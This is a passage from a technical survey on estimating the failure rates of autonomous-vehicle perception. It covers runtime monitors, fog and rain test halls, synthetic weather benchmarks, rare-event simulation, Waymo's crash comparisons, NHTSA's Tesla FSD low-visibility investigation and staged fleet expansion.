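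To meet a limit of one failure in 10,000 drives, the monitor would have to recognise 99% of unfamiliar conditions, even if its misses were independent. Showing that it does takes 299 drives in unfamiliar conditions without a miss. A team could collect that many drives in snow over several winters, but it can't collect a random sample of conditions it hasn't thought of, so the monitor's miss rate in those conditions is as uncertain as the detector's.

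Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, argue that an input's familiarity does not reliably indicate whether it is safe. They recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothing. The image is sharp and the object belongs to a known category, so neither noise removal nor a backup sensor would solve the problem.

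Some monitors come with guarantees, but these may cover only false alarms, which matter less than missed changes. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to tell which of two recordings is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, and is right half the time. A running score rises by 46% after each correct answer and falls by 46% after each wrong one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100 times its starting value, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

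There is generally no such guarantee for how long it takes to detect a real change. Even if the network is right every time, the score takes 13 recordings to reach 100. If the network is right less than about 62% of the time, the score tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. In the researchers' experiments, which included a simulated aircraft taxiing in changing light, the alarm always sounded before a failure. But they designed it for gradual change over many runs and say it is not meant for sudden rare events. It could alert an operator that the roads have changed with autumn, but it couldn't stop a car that is about to enter fog.

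*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that limits both false alarms and missed changes. It compares the robot's performance in the new place with a bound calculated from training, rather than examining how the surroundings look. It can also give an inconclusive result. In tests with a drone and a robot arm, a handful of trials was enough to detect a harmful change.

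However, those trials require the robot to operate in the new place and the method to measure how well it did. A drone can record how close it came to an obstacle, which gives some warning before a collision. A car that misses a pedestrian gets no such warning unless another sensor detects the person. A change in the failure rate also takes much longer to detect when failures are rare. If the rate of missed pedestrians rose from one in 10,000 encounters to one in 1,000, the first miss would take 1,000 encounters on average.

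Acting on an alarm can also create new failures. In the simulated room with pillars, Feldman and colleagues' original controller crashed in 52% of flights. When they made the controller treat the whole danger zone around past failures as an obstacle, it still crashed in 32%, mostly at the corners of obstacles, where the alarm had no stored failures. A controller that responded to an alarm by steering towards earlier safe flights crashed in 14%. A car that leaves a snowy main road when its monitor sounds would face a similar problem on the side streets, unless the team had recorded those in snow too.

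## Controlled weather tests and rare-event simulation

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that thick fog makes up 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that rate, a car would spend one hour in thick fog for every 10,000 hours of driving. To show that a system fails less than once in 100 hours of thick fog, a team would need about 300 failure-free hours in it, which would take about three million hours of driving. The alternative is to produce fog in a test hall or simulate it on a computer.

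Artificial weather also allows a fairer comparison, because a team in a test hall can keep the scene the same and change only the weather, whereas on the road the traffic may change too. Bijelic and colleagues trained detectors on clear-weather recordings from northern Europe and tested them on recordings from other places. In the easiest test category, the camera detector's average precision for cars was 85.4 in clear weather and 87.9 in dense fog. Fog doesn't help a camera, but the researchers explain that scores can rise when scenes become simpler, for example because fewer cars are on the road and they hide one another less.

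### Fog and rain in a test hall

Bijelic and colleagues also recorded a scene with a vehicle, a cyclist and pedestrians in a fog chamber, under day and night lighting. Visibility was 30, 40 or 50 m.

| Sensor | Effect of the fog |
|---|---|
| Lidar | Range fell to about 25 m, from 100 to 120 m in clear air |
| Colour camera | Lost detail as the fog grew denser |
| Gated camera, which times its exposure to a flash of infrared light | Avoided most of the glare from nearby droplets |
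| Radar | Little change |

The paper's introduction gives an even lower lidar range in fog or snow, under 20 m. The researchers measured loss of detail by how much values varied within small patches of each sensor's image. This measure shows which sensors fog affects, but not how often a detector misses a pedestrian.

A newer experiment, reported in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024), did test for pedestrians. The team placed a dummy at eight distances between 3 and 44 m in a hall at CARISSMA, a research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany. At each distance they recorded five seconds of radar and lidar data in fog with a visibility of 20 m or 6 m and in rain of 16 or 98 mm per hour. The dummy counted as detected if the radar returned at least one steady point from it on average, or the lidar at least ten.

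Fog weakened the lidar far more than the radar. In the heaviest rain, the radar unexpectedly recorded more points than usual within 15 m. Rain may therefore add false signals as well as weaken real ones.

The team then fitted a physical model of signal loss to the measurements. For lidar in fog, they had to reduce the loss in the standard formula to about a fifth of its value. A simulator using the uncorrected formula would have produced much more lidar signal loss than the fog in this hall caused.

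The experiment shows roughly where each sensor stops working, which helps a developer decide when the car should slow down or stop. It doesn't give a failure rate, because five seconds of data from one motionless dummy amount to little more than a single trial.

### Differences between artificial and real rain

The rain in a test facility may not match the intensity it is set to. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from CARISSMA's outdoor track and from PAVIN, a fog and rain hall run by the French public agency Cerema.

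| Facility | Setting, mm per hour | Measured, mm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoors | 10 | 8.7 |
| | 25 | 17.4 |
| | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| | 50 | 39 |
| | 101 | 83 |
| | 175 | 139 |

Two teams that both report testing at 50 mm per hour may therefore have tested in quite different rain. Drop size also matters. In one lidar test that Xia and colleagues describe, the number of points from a target fell as the artificial rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting, 120 mm per hour. The testers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. A reader who considered only the rain rate might wrongly conclude that lidar works better in the most intense rain than in somewhat lighter rain.

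Xia and colleagues propose measuring the drops along the sensor's line of sight and comparing their sizes and speeds with those of real rain. They measured the artificial rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 m area and found that it varied even within that area. The rain along the two paths they recommend corresponds to real rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm per hour.

Some differences are harder to correct. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera* notes that chamber walls can disturb radar and that chamber tests often leave out mud and slush. The Cerema hall is only 30 m long, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), so tests there can't show whether a sensor detects a pedestrian 80 m away in light fog.

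An outdoor track allows tests at longer distances. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drove towards a red car and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Road, where towers beside the track produce rain. They calculated the greatest distance at which a detector's score stays above a chosen threshold with a chosen probability, and averaged it over many thresholds. On a rainy night, the DyHead detector had slightly higher average precision for the car than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133), but this average distance was 22 m for DyHead and 37 m for GLIP, and a car needs distance to brake. The test covers only two targets, and the paper gives the rainfall rate as 64 mm per hour in one place and as 20 and 40 mm per hour in another.

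### Adding weather to recorded images

Altering existing images is cheaper still. A widely used benchmark applies 15 artificial corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, blur and noise, at several strengths. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked whether the results predict performance in real bad weather. They tested a range of networks that assign every pixel to a category such as road or car, all trained on Cityscapes. They ran each one on Cityscapes images with medium-strength corruptions and on ACDC, a collection of real street images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

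| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between the networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The low figure for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. More surprisingly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow gave the best prediction, although it looks unlike real snow. How an image looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a good test.

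A high correlation between scores in artificial and real snow means that networks that do better in one tend to do better in the other. The correlation could be perfect even if every network made ten times as many errors in real snow as in artificial snow. A developer can therefore use such a benchmark to choose between two networks, but not to find out how often either one fails in real snow. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far, even for snow, when they conclude that researchers don't need to collect real images of bad weather.

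Artificial weather may also leave some sensors unaffected. *FogDrive* (2026) adds fog to camera images and lidar points at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, but leaves the radar data unchanged because radar wavelengths are much larger than fog droplets. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) also leaves radar unchanged in rain and fog, partly because there is no validated model of radar losses. It also notes that in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bad weather mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar stay close to perfect. These choices are defensible, but they exclude any weather that disables all the sensors together, so a developer can't use such data to show that redundant sensors rarely fail at the same time.

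### Why plain simulation takes so many runs

Simulated drives are cheap, so a team might simply run a great many and count the failures. If each of n independent runs fails with a small probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and its standard deviation is about √(np). The relative error is therefore

√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

For a relative error of 10%, np must be 100, so the team needs n = 100/p runs. If one run in a million fails, that is 100 million runs.

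*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million simulations of a simple encounter between two vehicles at a junction. The simulations took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures, or one in about 160,000 runs. At that speed, studying a failure a thousand times rarer with the same precision would have taken decades.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a shortcut called subset simulation, which divides a rare event into more common steps. Suppose one approach in ten brings two cars within 20 m of each other, one in ten of those brings them within 15 m, and so on. Together, six such steps give a probability of one in a million, but each step's probability is easy to estimate.

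### Importance sampling

Another method is to simulate difficult cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the true probability of a case x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) × f(x).

Now suppose the tester draws cases with different probabilities, Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

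p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The failure rate is the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) over cases drawn from Q. The tester therefore gives each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs. The weights work like those for adapting recorded drives to a new city, except that here the tester can choose Q. The chosen Q must give some probability to every case in which the system can fail.

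Suppose fog occurs on one drive in 10,000, and a system fails on 1% of foggy drives and never otherwise. Its failure rate is one in a million. A tester simulates 20,000 drives, half of them in fog, so each foggy drive has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of the foggy drives fail, and the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001.

The relative error is about 10%, as with 100 million plain runs, but the tester has needed only 20,000.

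The danger comes from failures that the tester didn't expect. Suppose the same system also fails whenever low sun reflects off a wet road, which happens on one drive in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 simulated drives without fog includes this glare. In that case, the tester still reports one in a million with a relative error of 10%, and the results contain no sign that the true rate is eleven times the estimate.

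If the glare does appear, it causes a single failure with a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to about 101 in a million. The method is correct on average, but most individual tests give an estimate that is far too low.

### A crash that takes many missed frames

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied importance sampling to a perception system. In the CARLA simulator, a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind. The front car brakes suddenly, and the rear car has to detect it and brake. The test counts a crash if the distance from the rear car's windscreen camera to the front car falls below 2 m.

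The detector is YOLOv3, a neural network trained on real images from KITTI. CARLA's images look quite different, so running the detector on them would be misleading. Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced it with a perception error model, a small network that predicts the chance of a detection from facts such as the other vehicle's type, position and direction and how much of it is hidden. They trained this model on the detector's results for 37,498 labelled objects in KITTI. Twenty times a second, the simulation uses the predicted chance to determine at random whether the car detects the vehicle ahead.

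A crash requires a long series of misses. If the detector missed 1% of frames independently and had to miss 20 in a row, the probability would be 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. The researchers therefore used a sampling network that learns when to make the detector fail:

1. The network begins by imitating the error model, so nearly all runs are safe.
2. After 100 runs, the program selects the most dangerous few and adjusts the network to make runs like them more likely.
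3. It repeats this ten times, which takes 1,000 runs.
4. It simulates a final 100 runs and weights each crash by its probability under the error model divided by its probability under the sampling network.

The table compares this method with plain simulation and with a simpler version of importance sampling that makes the detector fail half the time at every distance. All figures except those for plain simulation are averages over ten repetitions.

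| Method | Crashes in the final runs | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | None given |
| Half of detections fail | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 18% |
| Half of detections fail | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 45% |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 76% |

The simpler version produced the most crashes and, with 100 runs, the smallest relative error, but its estimate was lower than the adaptive network's by a factor of about 10³³. The simpler version made the detector fail even when the cars were far apart and a miss did no harm. Every unnecessary miss made the simulated crash less probable under the error model, so the runs included almost none of the more likely ways to crash. The adaptive network kept the detector's accuracy at 98 to 99.9% at safe distances and reduced it only where failing to brake would cause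 a crash.

There was no reference value to check the result against, because plain simulation of an event this rare would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs for a 10% error. Innes and Ramamoorthy checked that the final runs included many crashes and that these were fairly probable under the error model. They also tried two other ways of ranking runs by danger, which gave estimates of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The agreement is some evidence that the sampling worked, but all three estimates depend on the same error model.

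That model is a much larger source of doubt. It treats misses in successive frames as independent given the other vehicle's type, position and visibility, as Salay and colleagues also assumed for their stopped car. Suppose one car in a million has an unusual shape that the detector never recognises. The crash probability in this scenario would then be at least one in a million, about 200 million times the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the model also leaves out weather, time of day and false detections. Their result is a good estimate for the simulated system, but it isn't evidence that a real car would crash so rarely.

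### From dangerous drivers to generated sensor data

Before researchers could generate convincing sensor data, much rare-event simulation varied the behaviour of other drivers. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results by how often real drivers make such moves. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The method tests how a vehicle handles dangerous traffic, but it doesn't show how a camera performs in snow.

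Some newer methods only search for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck. Two search programs found simulated collisions during merges and when other vehicles cut in, where plain simulation had found none. Such searches help engineers repair the software, but the number of failures they find is not a failure rate, and many of the failures may be duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a test program that produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four of those accidents were distinct.

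Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use generated sensor data to estimate real performance. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives with neural networks, so each real result F has a simulated counterpart G. With n such pairs and k further simulated drives, the estimate of average performance is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + average of βG over the further drives.

Here β is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The first average corrects for the simulator's errors, so the estimate stays close to correct even if the simulator is consistently too optimistic. The variance is

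(1/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is zero, the simulated drives add nothing. In a test with real driving data, 138 pairs gave as precise an estimate as 807 real samples alone. By this formula, such a saving requires a correlation of at least 0.91.

This is stronger evidence than a simulated failure rate alone, because the researchers measured how well the simulator matches reality. But the method estimates averages. If F records only failures and none of the 138 real drives contains one, the measured correlation is zero, so β is zero and the simulated drives do not improve the estimate, however many there are. Luo and colleagues say that rare failures need separate tests.

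### What repeated drives can add to a simulation

A simulation can't establish how often a condition occurs. In the fog example, if fog occurs on three drives in 10,000 instead of the assumed one, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and more simulation runs won't reveal the mistake. A team can estimate how often common conditions occur on a route by driving it on randomly chosen dates. If four of 40 such drives are in snow, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For a condition that occurs on one drive in 10,000, the team needs records from weather stations instead.

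A simulation also can't prove that its errors resemble real ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises researchers who report simulated failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real outcomes. With repeated drives, a team can check this directly by adding artificial snow to a clear recording of a junction and comparing the detector's errors with those on a real snowy drive past the same junction. If the detector misses twice as many parked cars in real snow as in artificial snow, at many junctions and on several snowy days, the artificial snow is probably too easy.

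Repeated drives can also improve a perception error model because, unlike separate images, they show how long misses last. A team could fit the model to some drives and check whether it predicts the number and length of misses on other drives in the same weather.

Such checks work only for errors common enough to appear in the recordings. Five snowy drives can show that a simulator makes perception in snow far too easy, but they are too few to confirm a simulated failure rate of one in a million. For rare and dangerous situations, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends measuring sensors on a test track and using fleet data to find out which situations matter. A simulator that matches real snow on one route may still be inaccurate for snow in another city.

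## Evidence from deployed vehicles

Vehicles in public service encounter each kind of weather as often as it occurs on their roads, so nobody has to imitate it. They also drive farther than any research team can. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it doesn't report separately.

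### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rates on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those of human drivers in the same places. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
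|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. The intervals use an exact calculation for Poisson counts, as Waymo's own intervals for crash rates do, but treat the human rate as exactly known. This understates the uncertainty for injuries, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police and Waymo has to correct the human rate for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

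An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in a peer-reviewed journal and covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, but more in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both could be right.

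Splitting the serious crashes by city leaves much less evidence for each city. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate.

| Area | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 85% |
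| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 160% |

Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Atlanta is compatible with a serious-crash rate well above the human one. In an earlier update, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo said that human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes over its Atlanta miles and its own cars had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over those miles. The Atlanta evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes, because there are more of them.

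Waymo splits its results by city and type of crash but not by weather. Comparing its cars with human drivers in the same county partly accounts for weather, since both operate in the same climate. It doesn't account for the hour of the day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also see the choice of roads as a limitation, because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

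### Why a crash rate is not a perception failure rate

A crash rate combines perception with everything that happens afterwards:

crash rate = (perception failure rate × share of failures that lead to a crash) + rate of crashes with other causes.

Waymo's crash rate is not enough to calculate how often its perception system makes errors, because nobody outside the company knows what share of those errors lead to a crash. Suppose perception errors caused all of Waymo's injury crashes, which occur 0.67 times per million miles. If one error in 1,000 leads to such a crash, the system makes an error about every 1,500 miles. If one in 100,000 does, it makes an error about every 15 miles.

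The share of detection errors that lead to crashes changes with the weather. Detecting a stopped car half a second late may be harmless on a dry road but cause a collision on ice. Crashes can therefore become more common in snow even if the detector works as well as it does in dry conditions.

Some crashes have little to do with the automated car's perception, such as when another driver runs into the back of a Waymo. Front-to-rear crashes, which include these cases, make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of them, compared with the 169 that human drivers would have had. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 for human drivers.

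A crash in Denver shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. Waymo said that its van had detected a pedestrian and stopped, and that another vehicle then hit it from behind. Witnesses told reporters that they had seen nobody crossing, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. A crash count doesn't show whether the van correctly detected a pedestrian and the other driver was too close, or whether a false detection contributed to the crash.

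Perception errors can also cause crashes that the comparison excludes. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. An example is a crash in which a Waymo brakes for an object that isn't there and the driver behind swerves into a third car.

A fleet operator could measure perception failures directly from its logs. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor's log that records every decision with the software version and driving conditions, so that analysts can judge each one later. They point to a large American trial of connected vehicles that recorded data ten times a second with matching video, which analysts later labelled for lighting and weather. In their hypothetical example, one software version makes 50,000 decisions on dry city streets by day, with two missed hazards and two false alarms. The upper bound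 on missed hazards is about 13 in 100,000 decisions, if the decisions are independent. Snowy streets would need a separate log. Waymo's public data files list crashes and miles, which are not enough for this calculation.

### Waymo's move into snowy cities

Waymo states that its five cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human record includes driving in snow. The 271.3 million miles therefore set no limit on the crash rate in snow, even after reweighting.

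*Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) set out Waymo's plans for winter. Waymo's cars already drove in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and the company said it would prepare for snow with the same methods. It had also announced a service in Denver, where it tested over the winter with people in the driver's seat.

Denver's winter was warm and dry. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, reports that Waymo expected data from snowier places to make up for the lack of snow, since "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet". This is a reasonable claim about training, but applying it to the failure rate in Denver assumes that snow in Minneapolis is similar enough to snow in Denver.

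*Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes video from six places, ranging from a freshly ploughed street in Philadelphia to harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. Waymo told Hunt that it was also learning how each city responds to snow, including road maintenance and closures. A city's response could affect localization, because ploughing determines where the snowbanks are, and the lidar tests around Toronto showed that snowbanks alone can upset localization. The video is evidence that the cars can drive through snow, but it gives no count of errors or miles.

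In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, at first only for employees. It opened the service to the public in September, in an area of about 60 square miles, before its driverless cars had spent a winter in the city. The vans there have a system that clears snow and ice from their sensors, and Waymo had spent years testing in winter weather in California's Sierra mountains and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026). In late November, Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company was still testing in snow.

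A first winter in Denver will provide little evidence about the rate of serious crashes in snow. If the Denver fleet eventually matches Atlanta's 8.6 million miles and drives 5% of them in snow, it will have driven 430,000 snowy miles. Even with no serious crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the crash rate would be about 7 per million miles, or 33 times the average human rate in Waymo's five cities. Lowering the bound to that human rate would take about 14 million snowy miles without a serious crash. The human rate may well be higher in snow, which would make the target easier to meet, but Waymo would need local data on how far people drive in snow to check.

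### Pausing in bad weather

A fleet can also stay off the road in bad weather, which protects the public but leaves that weather out of its driving record. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets and some of its cars blocked traffic. Waymo suspended service again on 23 November, this time before the storms arrived.

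Human drivers still have crashes on days when bad weather keeps robotaxis parked, and those crashes stay in the benchmark. Suppose snowy days make up 5% of human driving in a city but 15% of the crashes. A robotaxi fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers, but parks on snowy days, would have about 11% fewer crashes per mile. A few stormy days therefore can't explain a reduction of 82%. The effect could be larger in a city with long winters, where a comparison should leave the same days out of both records.

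The pauses followed a series of problems with water. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. It updated the software but had to pause its Atlanta service when a car again drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In most of the November incidents, cars instead stopped at water and got in the way.

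These incidents are limited evidence about perception because the news reports don't establish why the cars drove into floods. A car may mistake the water for wet road or misjudge its depth, or its planning software may accept a risk that perception reported correctly. The reports do show that a known failure recurred after an update.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated a perception problem more directly, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). This driver-assistance software steers and brakes while a person supervises. It relies on cameras, and a separate function is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warn the driver.

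NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 in response to four crash reports. In one of the crashes, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to determine whether FSD could "detect and respond appropriately" to reduced visibility, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla's updates had changed.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, as NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records. By then it had nine crashes on its list, with one death and one injury. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* puts the number of vehicles at 3.2 million and quotes the agency's findings:

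- **Late or missing warnings.** In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.
- **Lost vehicles.** Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.
- **A partial remedy.** Tesla changed the detection function after the fatal crash, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes.
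- **Incomplete records.** Limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led it to report too few crashes.

The investigation remained open in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for more information about cases where FSD may fail to warn the driver in time. An engineering analysis often comes just before a recall, but the agency can close one without a recall. Its findings so far are preliminary.

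The function under investigation is a monitor, and it appears to have failed at the same time as the detector it checks. The cameras missed the car ahead, and the warning came too late or not at all. Nine crashes are enough to reject a claim that the monitor always warns in time.

The nine crashes aren't enough to show how often FSD fails. Calculating a failure rate requires the distance these cars drove in glare, fog or dust with FSD switched on, and the number of vehicles can't replace that figure. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if the distance was 10 million miles, but 0.009 if it was a billion. The count may also be incomplete, and it excludes every time an attentive driver braked in time.

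Percentages within the nine crashes are almost as uncertain. Even if the nine were a random sample, the share of crashes that the update would have affected could lie anywhere between 7% and 70%. They are not, because investigators learn mainly of crashes that someone reports. The cases are most useful to a developer as a list of conditions to test, such as a stopped car against low sun, because a test can supply the missing denominator.

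### What Waymo's disengagements could predict

Before driverless service began, researchers had fewer crashes to count, so they often counted disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. Disengagements happen much more often than crashes, which makes a trend visible sooner.

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of disengagements from Waymo's road tests with software reliability growth models. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers fix a program, and extend that trend to forecast later failures. The researchers used several models, compared each one's earlier forecasts with what happened next, and corrected its later forecasts for the errors they found. This correction is called recalibration. If a model had regularly predicted too long a wait for the next disengagement, for example, recalibration would shorten its predictions.

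They concluded that such forecasts could help a company plan its tests. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues explain why a falling trend is not suitable for safety claims. In an invented example, test cars make 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles, and the drivers catch 990 of them. An update removes 900 of the errors that drivers would have caught. Disengagements fall from 990 to 90, but the ten uncaught errors remain. If the drivers then trust the car more and pay less attention, they may miss 20 of the remaining 100 errors. Disengagements would then fall to 80, even though uncaught errors had doubled.

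The same can happen when an automatic safety system replaces the driver, because its success depends on which errors the main software still makes. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less. These 51 months of data are now mainly of historical interest, since driverless fleets have no driver to disengage the software and have had enough crashes to compare directly.

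### New software and old miles

Waymo's comparison pools all software releases since driverless service began. The company says that smaller groups would have less statistical power, and that newer miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so roughly a fifth of the 271.3 million came from the following three months.

Pooling miles across software releases is appropriate for measuring what the service has done so far, but it is a weak basis for predicting how the next release will perform. By mid-2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. If Waymo replaced its software every month, a month without a serious crash would put the upper bound on that release's serious-crash rate at about 83% of the human rate, compared with 13% for the pooled record.

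A bad release could also go unnoticed in the total. If one month's software caused serious crashes at ten times the earlier rate, the expected number would be about two, with a 15% chance of none. Even two such crashes would lower the pooled reduction only from 95% to about 92%.

Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all earlier evidence would be too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for a new software version as for a new city. With the figures from their example about deaths, resolving a 1% doubt that an update is harmless would take about five weeks of further driving at Waymo's mid-2026 pace, and resolving a 20% doubt would take about ten months. The software would have to stay unchanged during that time.

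Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have since extended this approach. According to Salako and Muhammad, they show how safe driving before a change can support a claim about safety after it, if the assessor can justify assumptions about improvement. In related work that uses prior confidence that the software is free of faults, earlier driving can strengthen a claim when there is little data on the new version.

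The assumption that an update improves perception is hardest to defend for rare conditions. Suppose an update halves the failure rate outside snow, from 10 to 5 in a million encounters, but quadruples it in snow, from 100 to 400. If snow makes up 1% of encounters, the overall rate still falls by 18%, and a fleet in Phoenix would experience only the improvement. With recordings of a snowy route, a developer can run both versions on the same images and look for new errors before the update reaches any car.

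### Expanding a fleet in stages

Companies usually start with few vehicles and add more as they accumulate miles without a failure. Bishop and colleagues have turned this practice into a method they call "confidence bootstrapping". According to Salako and Muhammad, the method links each stage of deployment to a conservative Bayesian estimate of the chance that the vehicles will complete a limited further period without a failure. The early stages expose few people to risk, and their evidence supports longer predictions later.

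A simplified calculation with invented beliefs shows how this works. An assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle will practically never cause a certain kind of crash, and has no idea of its failure rate otherwise. Before any driving, the assessor can promise only a 90% chance that the first stage will be clean. After n clean miles, the chance that the next m miles will also be clean is at least the smallest value of

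[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ],

where x can be any failure rate per mile. The smallest value belongs to a vehicle good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon.

| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles so far | 99.6% |
| 29% of the miles so far | 99.0% |
| As many miles as so far | 97.4% |
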